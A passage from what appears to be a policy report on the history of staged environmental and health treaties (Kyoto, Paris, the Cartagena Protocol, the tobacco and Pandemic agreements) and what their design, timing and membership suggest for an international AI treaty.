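This history can be read as a retreat. Under Kyoto, a government that exceeded its emissions total and did not buy enough allowances to cover the excess was in breach of international law. Paris sets no such total, and governments that set their own targets are tempted to set easy ones. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that the countries on track to meet their targets have typically chosen ones that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway.

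Parties have also complied unevenly with the procedural duties. New targets were due in early 2025, but under a third of parties had submitted one by the end of September, according to NewClimate's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). A year later, about two-thirds had.

On the other reading, voluntary targets were a concession needed to get nearly every country to join. Kyoto's limits never applied to China, which became the largest emitter during the 2000s, and the United States stayed outside the Protocol, so the limits covered well under a third of world emissions. Barrett had criticised the Protocol in *Environment and Statecraft* for giving countries no strong reason to join or comply. Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement, although the United States has since left.

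The timing supports this second reading. Canada, Japan and Russia rejected further binding limits before the Paris Agreement existed, so Paris did not draw them away from Kyoto. By the time governments gave up binding limits, those limits covered too little of the world to achieve much. However, the argument also depends on wide membership being worth major concessions. That is plausible for greenhouse gases, which every country emits, but less so for frontier AI, where a few countries do most of the development. An AI treaty with nearly 200 members but without a binding limit on the United States or China would lack its most important provision.

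### What happened to emissions

World greenhouse gas emissions are more than 50% higher than in 1990. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary, reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while another 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

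Global emissions totals cannot show what the treaties achieved, since emissions might have grown faster without them. Several economists have tried to isolate the effect of Kyoto's limits. This is difficult mainly because countries chose whether to accept a limit, and those already planning to cut emissions were probably more willing to accept one. To address this, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on a Kyoto commitment. Membership has no obvious influence on emissions, but states that join one treaty of this sort tend to join others. The paper estimated that a commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. It also measured each country's carbon footprint, which counts emissions from producing the goods the country consumes, wherever they are made,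 and found no reduction because imports had made up the difference.

Maamoun's *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019) reached a similar figure by a different method. The paper used data from countries without emission limits to estimate what countries with limits would have emitted without the treaty, and found that their actual emissions were about 7% lower. Almer and Winkler's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017) made a similar comparison for individual countries and found little evidence of any effect on the major emitters.

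The limits probably had some effect at home, but even the higher estimate is at most about 2% of world emissions, before accounting for production that moved abroad. The compliance record looks better. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 fully participating countries complied, though nine did so only by acquiring allowances or credits from elsewhere. But many of the easiest successes were in former communist countries whose industries had collapsed before the Protocol was negotiated.

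The record since Paris is harder to judge because every country joined at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Solar and wind power also spread faster over that period than in even the most optimistic forecasts, but the agreement is only partly responsible for that growth.

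The targets remain far too weak. If countries met their latest ones in full, emissions would fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining scenario requires a 45% cut, with warming peaking at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Warming would reach 2.6°C this century under the current targets and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

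### How much of the delay came from the design?

Kyoto's limits began to apply fifteen years and eight months after states adopted the UNFCCC. That period divides into four parts, and staging explains some of them much better than others.

Nearly three years passed between the adoption of the convention and the Berlin Mandate, largely because of the convention's design. The drafters had left the review of the first duties to the COP, which could not meet until the convention entered into force. The ozone negotiators had not waited for their convention to enter into force before negotiating limits. Climate negotiators kept meeting in the meantime, but they had no mandate to agree on limits.

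Negotiating the Protocol then took two years and eight months, slightly longer than the gap between Vienna and Montreal. Any treaty with national limits would have taken about as long.

Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years, by far the longest part of the process. The cause was fairly clearly its binding numerical limits on emissions. The UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement, which set no such limits, involved much the same states and legislatures but entered into force in 22 and 11 months. A staged design does require states to ratify twice, but a single treaty with Kyoto's limits would have faced the same US Senate and the same threshold for entry into force.

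The limits began in January 2008, almost three years after entry into force, because governments had chosen that date in 1997 to give their economies time to adjust. The limits would have begun then even if ratification had been quicker.

Staging therefore accounts for perhaps three of the fifteen years. The larger obstacle was the cost of the limits. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and the convention acknowledges the special difficulties of countries that depend on producing or burning them. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein used estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it benefits of about $12 billion, whereas the benefits of cutting CFCs were many times the cost. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but figures like these were in circulation when the United States made its decision on Kyoto.

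A 1992 treaty with binding limits would probably have failed or gone ahead without the United States, which refused a binding target at the time. Even so, three years may understate the design's disadvantages. Because the Protocol was a separate treaty, the United States could reject it and remain a full party to the convention, taking part in every COP and helping to decide what came next. It could also attend the Protocol's own meetings as an observer without a vote. A single treaty would have forced it to choose between accepting a limit and leaving altogether, though it might well have left.

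Vague duties also made it easier for opponents of emissions cuts to delay them. Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, attribute the continued rise in emissions to causes in nine areas, from international governance and the fossil fuel industry to economics and inequality. They identify power, including that of vested interests, as the common factor. If they are right, the interests that later exploited the loose wording of 1992 had partly caused it, and a different treaty design would not have removed those interests.

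The effects of the delay are easier to measure than its causes. In 2019, countries could still have limited the overshoot of 1.5°C to 0.1°C by cutting emissions by an average of 5.0% a year until 2030. UNEP's current scenario requires cuts of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, and temperatures would still peak at a higher level.

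## What does the biodiversity convention show about regulating a new technology by protocol?

The ozone and climate protocols limit pollutants that industry had produced for decades. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), adopted in the same month as the climate convention, led to a protocol on the genetic modification of crops, a technology that companies were only beginning to sell. Because the technology was new, this protocol is a closer precedent for AI. Most governments joined, but the protocol mainly regulates trade in modified organisms rather than their development, and the countries that grew nearly all modified crops did not join.

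### A duty to consider a protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) entered into force in December 1993. It requires parties to draw up national biodiversity strategies, monitor species and habitats, set up protected areas and report on what they have done. Most of these duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", so a government can comply even if its country is losing forest.

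The convention is more specific about genetically modified organisms, which it calls living modified organisms. Each party must control the risks from these organisms at home, and the parties together must "consider the need for and modalities of a protocol" on their safe transfer, handling and use. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a history of the negotiations by the convention's secretariat, describes this wording as a compromise between countries that wanted to make a protocol mandatory and countries that wanted only a duty to consider one.

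Even this weak clause put the subject on the COP's agenda. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) recounts that African countries led by Ethiopia called for negotiations, and that developing countries dismissed UNEP's voluntary guidelines of 1995 as insufficient. Richer countries resisted, but in November 1995 the COP set up a working group to negotiate a protocol and asked it to try to finish in 1998. The CBD did more for its first protocol than the Vienna Convention did for the Montreal Protocol, because it gave countries with little biotechnology of their own a forum in which to demand rules. But the mandate came three and a half years after the convention was adopted, and as part of the compromise it focused on organisms that cross borders.

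Governments took this step without scientific evidence that modified organisms had caused any damage. Kummer Peiry cites the protocol as an example of precaution, the principle that governments may act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain.

### Collapse and recovery

The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. The last session, in Cartagena, Colombia, was supposed to end with the protocol's adoption, but delegates arrived with hundreds of passages still bracketed as not yet agreed. When the chair, Veit Koester, replaced these with his own compromise wording, more than 50 countries recorded reservations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999). The Colombian environment minister, Juan Mayr, then moved the talks into a group of ten negotiators who spoke for blocs of countries.

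The main exporters of modified crops formed the Miami Group, made up of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which wanted to require importers' consent for as many organisms as possible. The European Union, where modified food had become deeply unpopular, took a position between the two, as did a group of Central and Eastern European countries and a Compromise Group that included Japan, Mexico and Switzerland.

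On the last night the EU offered a package that would have dropped an importer's explicit right to refuse an organism without full scientific certainty. In return, the protocol's parties would decide at their first meeting how the consent procedure should apply to bulk commodities such as grain. Every other bloc supported the package, but the Miami Group refused, and the talks broke down. As the campaign group Third World Network pointed out at the time, the United States could negotiate but not vote because it had never ratified the CBD. Its lack of a vote hardly mattered, because the talks worked by consensus and the other members of the Miami Group could object.

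Mayr suspended the conference and held informal meetings over the following year. Each bloc sent two spokespersons to a round table, and Mayr drew lots to set the speaking order. The conference resumed in Montreal in January 2000 and adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety on 29 January. The protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003, after fifty ratifications.

In the central trade in Montreal, exporters secured a separate, much lighter rule for bulk commodities, and importers recovered the right to act on precaution, which the EU had been ready to give up in Cartagena. The protocol includes this right in its operative articles, although the Miami Group had wanted to confine precaution to the preamble, the objective and an annex. The blocs did not settle how the protocol relates to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The preamble states that the protocol does not change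 existing rights and obligations, but also that this is "not intended to subordinate" it to other agreements. The U.S. State Department (2000) told Americans that WTO rights were unaffected.

The Like-Minded Group lost on several other points. The consent procedure does not cover organisms in transit or in closed facilities, and the protocol largely excludes medicines for humans. Ethiopia had refused to accept a protocol without rules on liability for damage, but the parties only agreed to negotiate them later. The last dispute was over labelling paperwork. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) attributes this to money, since exporters would have to pay for labelling at once, whereas negotiators could leave the wording on precaution open to interpretation.

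### How advance informed agreement works

The protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism that the importing country will release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000) sets out the articles.

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell a new modified maize seed to farmers in Kenya, and both countries are parties.

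1. **Notification.** Brazil, or the company on its instructions, notifies the Kenyan authority in writing. The notification describes the genetic change, the intended use and quantity, the seed's legal status in Brazil and any existing risk assessment. Brazilian law must require this information to be accurate. Kenya receives it on 1 January.
2. **Acknowledgement.** Kenya has 90 days, until 1 April, to confirm receipt and say whether it will follow its own law, which must be consistent with the protocol, or the protocol's procedure. Here it chooses the protocol's procedure and states that the seed may enter only with its written consent.
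3. **Risk assessment.** Kenya must ensure that someone assesses the risks scientifically. It can make the company do the work and pay for it.
4. **Decision.** Kenya has 270 days from receipt, until 28 September, to approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. If it asks for more data and the company takes 60 days to supply them, the deadline moves to 27 November. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.

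If Kenya misses the deadline, the company cannot treat its silence as consent. Kenya can also refuse the seed when the science is uncertain, and change its decision later if new evidence of harm appears. It publishes its decision in the Biosafety Clearing-House, a shared online database.

The protocol's strictest procedure does not apply to a shipload of modified maize that Kenya will use as food or animal feed. A country that approves a crop for such uses at home has 15 days to announce this in the Clearing-House, and importing countries then decide under their own laws whether to accept it. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will carry out a risk assessment and decide within 270 days. The shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. Most modified crops are traded internationally as commodities of this kind, so the strictest procedure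 covers only a small part of the trade.

### Who stayed outside

The protocol now has 173 parties, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. Uruguay, which joined in 2011, is the only party from the Miami Group. The other members, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Chile, never joined. Importers therefore gave up much of what they did in Montreal to satisfy countries that never became parties, although importers that depended on cheap feed may also have wanted the commodity exemption.

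The Cartagena Protocol gave exporters little reason to join. It requires only that trade with non-parties be "consistent with the objective" of the protocol, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted such trade. The staged design added an obstacle for the United States, which would have to ratify the CBD before it could join.

Staying out of the protocol also had a legal advantage. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU over its delays in approving genetically modified crops. The EU cited the protocol in its defence, but in 2006 the WTO panel declined to take it into account because some countries bound by the trade rules, including the three complainants, had not joined the protocol.

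The rules on liability took much longer. The parties were supposed to try to finish them within four years of their first meeting in 2004. They adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on 15 October 2010, and it entered into force on 5 March 2018. It obliges parties to make whoever controlled the organism respond to any damage, but leaves compensation largely to national law. It has only 55 parties, and neither China nor Brazil is among them.

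Commercial planting of genetically modified crops expanded rapidly throughout these negotiations. The best-known figures come from the International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA), an organisation that promotes the crops and has received industry funding.

| Year | Stage of the treaties | Modified crops worldwide, million hectares |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Working group first meets | 1.7 |
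| 1999 | Talks collapse in Cartagena | 39.9 |
| 2000 | States adopt the Cartagena Protocol | 44.2 |
| 2003 | Cartagena Protocol enters into force | 67.7 |
| 2010 | Parties adopt the liability protocol | 148 |
| 2018 | Liability protocol enters into force | 191.7 |

The area planted with genetically modified crops grew 26-fold between the first negotiating session and the adoption of the Cartagena Protocol. In 2000 the United States, Argentina and Canada had 98% of it. Their share had fallen to about 58% by 2018, mainly because farmers in Brazil and India, both parties to the protocol, had started growing the crops. The protocol was meant to let importing countries decide for themselves, and some decided in favour, so this growth does not mean that it failed. But by the time it took effect, governments were regulating a well-established industry whose crops already covered an area larger than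 France.

### Protocols on trade, targets for everything else

The CBD's other protocol, the Nagoya Protocol, also covers material that moves from one country to another. A company that wants to use genetic material from a plant, animal or microbe generally needs the consent of the country that provides it and must agree to share the benefits. Brazil and other developing countries pressed for the protocol because they considered the voluntary guidelines of 2002 too weak. The parties adopted it in October 2010, and it entered into force in October 2014, according to AMPEID's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-Sharing*.

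Neither protocol deals with the main causes of biodiversity loss. In 2019 the intergovernmental scientific panel on biodiversity, IPBES, ranked changes in the use of land and sea first, followed by direct exploitation such as fishing and logging. The CBD's parties have never adopted a protocol on either. Instead, at the same 2010 meeting in Nagoya, they adopted the 20 non-binding Aichi targets. One was to at least halve the rate of natural habitat loss by 2020. The convention's review that year, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5*, found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partly met six.

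In December 2022 the parties replaced them with the Kunming-Montreal framework, which has 23 targets for 2030, again without a legal duty to meet them. The best-known target is to protect 30% of the world's land and sea. By 2024 countries had protected about 17.6% of the land and 8.4% of the ocean. The parties had also agreed to revise their national strategies by the COP of late 2024, but only 44 of the 196 had done so when that meeting closed.

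Other treaties cover some of the damage, including those on climate change, fisheries and trade in endangered species, and a protocol on habitats might have done no better than the targets. But it is fairly clear that developing countries obtained protocols on subjects where they wanted something from foreign companies, whereas a protocol on habitats would have required nearly every government to restrict its own farmers, loggers and builders. Having protocols is therefore poor evidence that a convention is dealing with its central problem. Villalobos and Maas warn that an AI convention could prove ineffective, like many earlier framework conventions, unless it also contains strong obligations on some issues.

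### What carries over to AI

An AI protocol that followed the Cartagena Protocol would require a developer to notify each country before offering a new model there, submit evidence on its risks and wait for a decision. Countries without AI companies might well support this, as countries without biotechnology companies did. They could also apply it to developers from outside the treaty if their markets were large enough. China showed this in 2013, when it turned away American maize containing a genetically modified variety it had not approved. However, China acted under its own law, as a large importer can with or without a protocol.

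Such a rule would not replace a limit on training. A country that refuses a modified seed avoids most of the risk, because the plants mainly affect the area where they grow. But refusing an AI model would not protect a country from a cyberattack that someone abroad carries out with it, or from the effects of the developer losing control of the system. Refusal is also harder to enforce for AI. Seed arrives at a port, but people can use a model over the internet or, if the developer has released it, download a copy.

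Delay in the biosafety talks also did less harm than a similar delay might do with AI. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. Governments could therefore negotiate for years while planting expanded and correct their decisions afterwards, which they may not be able to do with a dangerous AI system.

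The Miami Group's conduct is probably the most relevant warning. Under a consensus rule, the leading producers could insist on a weaker protocol and then decline to join it. The United States and China could do the same in negotiations on AI. Other governments would then have to decide whether to offer concessions before the leading developers had committed to anything.

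## How long do protocols usually take, and do weak treaties grow stronger?

Negotiators adopted the Cartagena Protocol nearly eight years after they adopted its framework convention, and it entered into force more than eleven years after that convention's adoption, which is fairly typical. The table gives the same two intervals for six framework conventions. For each, it uses the first protocol with specific obligations, so it leaves out a 1984 protocol that only set out how countries would share the cost of monitoring Europe's air pollution.

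| Convention | Adopted | First protocol with specific obligations | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | November 1979 | Helsinki Protocol on sulphur | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Conventional weapons | October 1980 | Three protocols, adopted with the convention | 0 | 3.1 |
| Ozone | March 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Climate | May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | 5.6 | 12.8 |
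| Biodiversity | May 1992 | Cartagena Protocol | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Tobacco | May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade | 9.5 | 15.3 |

The WHO's assembly adopted the tobacco convention on 21 May 2003, and the parties adopted its protocol about 9.5 years later, on 12 November 2012. According to the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, the protocol entered into force on 25 September 2018, about 15.3 years after the adoption of the convention.

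The median for all six is 5.6 years to adoption and about nine and a half years to entry into force. But the weapons convention was not really staged, since its first protocols came with it. Without it, the median to adoption is still 5.6 years (range 2.5 to 9.5), and the median to entry into force rises to 11.3 years (range 3.8 to 15.3).

Five cases are too few for a forecast, and all five eventually led to a protocol. The desertification convention of 1994 and the UN convention on international rivers of 1997 still have none. Counting both as still waiting moves the medians to 7.7 and 12.8 years. Counting them this way may be a little misleading, because their drafters relied more on national programmes and agreements for individual rivers than on protocols. The protocols in the table also differ in kind. Helsinki, Montreal and Kyoto set numerical limits on emissions or production, whereas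 the biosafety and tobacco protocols mostly regulate trade.

### Air pollution, tobacco and weapons

The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. It needed sixteen ratifications and had them in under two years. This seems to have been easy because, according to the preamble in the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1987), a number of countries had already decided to make the same cut, and some parties to the convention would not be signing. The United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, all large emitters, stayed out. Ringquist and Kostadinova compared European countries in a 2005 study and found that those that ratified the protocol cut their emissions, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

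The later protocols were more demanding. In 1994 the parties replaced the flat 30% cut with a separate target for each country, based partly on how much acid its neighbours' soils and lakes could tolerate, and the United Kingdom accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. The Gothenburg Protocol of November 1999 set national ceilings for four pollutants. It also needed sixteen ratifications but entered into force only in May 2005, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. Stricter content probably explains much of the longer wait, since the required number of ratifications was the same.

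Apart from ozone, this is the best case of a weak treaty growing stronger, although outside events contributed. West Germany, which had resisted controls, began supporting them in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. Gas then replaced much of Britain's coal, and heavy industry collapsed in the former communist countries. The convention's monitoring showed governments where their pollution went, but it is hard to say how much they would have cut emissions without the convention.

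The wait for the tobacco protocol, apparently the longest in the table, mattered less than the figures suggest because the convention was a hybrid that already included specific obligations. It required health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a packet within three years and, as far as a country's constitution allowed, a ban on advertising within five. The protocol deals only with smuggling, through licences for manufacturers and a system for tracking packets. Negotiations on it began in 2008, nearly five years into the 9.5-year wait.

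Ratification was then slow. The first came in December 2013 and the fortieth, the number required, in June 2018. South Korea hosted the conference that adopted the protocol and signed it on the first possible day, but has never ratified it. China, the largest producer of cigarettes, hasn't ratified it either. The protocol now has 72 parties, far fewer than the convention.

The conventional weapons treaty avoided this problem by requiring every state that joined to accept at least two of its protocols. The first three restricted mines and incendiary weapons and banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The next protocol, a ban on blinding laser weapons, came fifteen years later, in October 1995, so adopting some limits at the start did not make later ones come quickly. The rules on mines were also weak, and in 1997 the states that wanted a full ban agreed on one outside the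 convention.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The newest case is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after three years of negotiation. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Support was this broad partly because governments had left the most contentious subject to an annex.

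The annex is supposed to set up a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers supply vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The agreement already sets a target of 20% of a manufacturer's production during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated. It does not settle who has to sign a contract, when, or on what terms.

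Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. This rule helps developing countries because no government can join the treaty without accepting the part on sharing benefits, whereas governments could join the tobacco convention without accepting its protocol. But a year and a half after adoption, even the parts everyone agreed on are not yet binding.

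The annex was due in May 2026, when the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame developed countries, which were reluctant to make users sign a binding contract when they obtain a pathogen or its sequence. They write for the Third World Network, which takes the developing countries' side in this dispute. Manufacturers argue that such conditions would slow research when speed matters most.

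A round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus on several basic points, including the use of the term "pathogens with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, in *WHO*). Some delegations said they saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

The next round lasted two weeks and ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The working group's mandate, which the Third World Network quotes, had allowed for a special session of the Assembly in 2026. But governments are now aiming for the regular session in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS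 Annex* (2026).

If they keep to that date, the annex will have taken two years, less time than any of the staged protocols in the table. They may have moved faster because nobody can sign the agreement yet and because they remember Covid-19. But ratification would only be starting then.

### Is a single treaty faster?

A detailed single treaty should be quicker than a framework convention followed by a protocol, because it needs only one round of ratification. A fair comparison has to measure both designs from the start of formal talks, since a single treaty has no earlier convention to count from.

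| Single treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | Entry into force | Years from talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1965 | 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 |
| Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants | 1998 | 2001 | May 2004 | 6 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | 2010 | 2013 | August 2017 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | 17 |
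| Law of the sea | 1973 | 1982 | November 1994 | 21 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1994 | 1996 | Not in force | Almost 33 so far |
| Plastics | 2022 | None yet | None | 4 so far |

The NPT was quick because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it and it required little of them. In 1967 they presented identical drafts. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire any, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't join until 1992. The United States and China might be able to agree just as quickly on an AI treaty that mainly restrained other countries.

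Limits on the great powers themselves took longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, sets deadlines for destroying stockpiles and allows inspectors to visit at short notice. Negotiators worked on it for years before the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and the treaty took another decade to enter into force. It is still one of the most successful treaties of this kind, with 193 parties. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023.

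The other cases show how a single treaty can stall. Industrialised countries rejected the law of the sea convention's rules on seabed mining, and most of them joined only after a 1994 agreement rewrote those rules. The test ban can enter into force only once 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China, which never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments meant to finish the plastics treaty by the end of 2024, but sessions in Busan that December and in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreed text. Countries that want to limit plastic production disagree with oil producers that want a treaty about waste.

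Single treaties are not clearly faster once these failures are included. The median for the seven is between 7 and 17 years, depending on when, or whether, the plastics talks succeed. Counted the same way, the five staged cases took from about 7 years for ozone to 18 for tobacco, with a median of 14. A different choice of treaties could easily change either median. For example, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines took less than two and a half years from the start of talks to entry into force, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

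When a protocol fails, the parties still have a convention, regular meetings and a duty to report. The plastics negotiators, who are working on a single treaty, have none of these so far. The test ban is an exception among single treaties, because governments set up a monitoring network without waiting for entry into force, and nuclear tests became rare after 1996. For a technology that changes as quickly as AI, speed may matter more. A single treaty can bind its parties within five to seven years if the main powers agree on its content. Of the staged treaties, only those on ozone came close to that speed, helped by the early start on the protocol.

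### What makes a treaty deepen

Of the five staged conventions, only those on ozone and air pollution led to limits that became steadily stricter. The parties to the climate convention gave up binding emissions totals, and the tobacco and biodiversity protocols cover narrower subjects than their conventions. Much of the research on why some treaties grow stronger concerns how many states should join at the start.

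Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, favour starting a treaty with a small group of keen states. In their model, each state has a preferred level of cooperation, and the members vote on one level for everybody. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives an example with eleven states ranked from the keenest to the most reluctant. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, the treaty is set at the sixth state's preferred level. If only the five keenest join, it is set at the third state's level, which is deeper. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept the stricter level. On this reasoning, a framework convention open to every government is a poor start, because reluctant governments help to set the first limits.

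Gilligan objects that the result depends on requiring every member to adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that can set a different level for each member, and every state it invites has to accept. If a member later cheats, the others go back to polluting as much as they want for a while.

In one of Gilligan's examples, four countries would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would like to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6 in total. A treaty among all five lets the fifth country emit 1.34 units but still cuts the total to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, it keeps emitting 2 units, and the four cut less because each gets less in return. The total is then about 3.5, so the broader treaty also makes deeper cuts.

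The fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts and make none itself. In the model, it joins only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. Real treaties usually enter into force without some of the countries that matter, which gives those countries a reason to hold back.

European sulphur policy fits Gilligan's account fairly well. The United Kingdom refused the flat 30% cut of 1985 and accepted its own target in 1994, though by then it was already replacing coal with gas. For AI, a single ceiling on training compute for all countries would be closer to the model of Downs and colleagues, so reluctant members would probably push to raise it. Separate national ceilings might avoid this, but a country that is ahead would probably demand a higher one, and its rivals would have little reason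 to agree.

Evidence from actual treaties suggests that strong first texts deter fewer states than is often assumed. Bernauer and colleagues (2013) examined which features of more than 200 global environmental treaties were associated with wider membership. Specific obligations deterred states from joining, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and financial or technical assistance attracted them. They conclude that governments need not always water down a treaty to win more members. Their data cover which states joined, not whether the treaties later became stricter.

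In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states conclude shallower trade agreements the first time because their preferences differ more, but they expect this difference to disappear in follow-up agreements. If this holds outside trade, it would support the staged design. It may not, because a country can deny lower tariffs to outsiders, whereas a thicker ozone layer or the absence of a dangerous AI system benefits everyone, including countries that have accepted no limits.

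All these models assume that governments want cooperation and differ only over how much. *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (Dimitrov, 2019) questions this, drawing on participation in 21 rounds of negotiations over ten years and interviews with diplomats and other participants. It finds that governments sometimes deliberately create institutions whose mandates prevent them from making or carrying out policy. Examples include the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord. Such institutions hide the failure of talks and relieve public pressure for something better.

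Because Dimitrov studied institutions that turned out to be empty, his article doesn't show how common they are among framework conventions, but it does suggest reading a new body's mandate closely. The parties to the air pollution convention could negotiate protocols through its governing body, but the Forum on Forests has spent a quarter of a century discussing forests without the power to regulate them. If governments gave an AI convention's COP a mandate only to exchange views, we would have little reason to expect limits to follow.

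## What does the first treaty make hard to change?

A framework convention fixes the COP's mandate early, along with the objective, the principles, any division of the parties into groups, and the terms for joining, amending and leaving. It usually leaves open the numbers, the methods of measurement and the deadlines. States can change the convention later, but this normally takes an amendment, which needs the consent of many governments that may prefer the text as it is. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for making a commitment hard to change or leave once states have accepted it.

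### What to fix and what to leave open

Numbers in a treaty go out of date faster than its aims. The 1992 climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Governments turned this objective into a temperature goal in the Paris Agreement, and in 2021 and 2023 the Paris parties settled on 1.5°C in decisions that did not need ratification. In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated these later texts as specifying the 1992 objective (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Because that objective contains no figure, negotiators could update the goal without reopening the convention.

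Procedure is also a good candidate for early agreement, because before talks on a specific limit begin, governments don't know which voting rule will favour them. Once they know, those that benefit from the existing rule will defend it.

Negotiators risk entrenching something that is bound to change, or postponing a decision that will never again be so easy to make. The climate convention's negotiators made both mistakes when they listed the industrialised countries by name and left the voting rule to the COP.

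### The 1992 list of industrialised countries

Annex I of the convention originally listed the European Community and 35 countries: the 24 members of the OECD at the time and 11 countries of the former Soviet bloc. A shorter list, Annex II, named the OECD members, which had to help pay for action in developing countries. The lists applied the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries that have emitted more and can afford more should do more. The division fit the world of 1992 reasonably well, and developing countries might not have joined without it.

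But the convention contained no test, such as income or emissions per person, that would add a country to the list as its economy grew. The COP could add a country only with that country's approval. Six European states joined Annex I after the Kyoto conference, and Malta and Cyprus followed years later. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed off the list, as did Singapore and the rich Gulf states.

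Negotiators used the list, first in the Berlin Mandate and then at Kyoto, to decide which countries would have binding limits. Countries outside Annex I produced about a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and produce about two-thirds now. Kyoto's limits would therefore have covered a shrinking share of emissions even if every industrialised country had accepted them.

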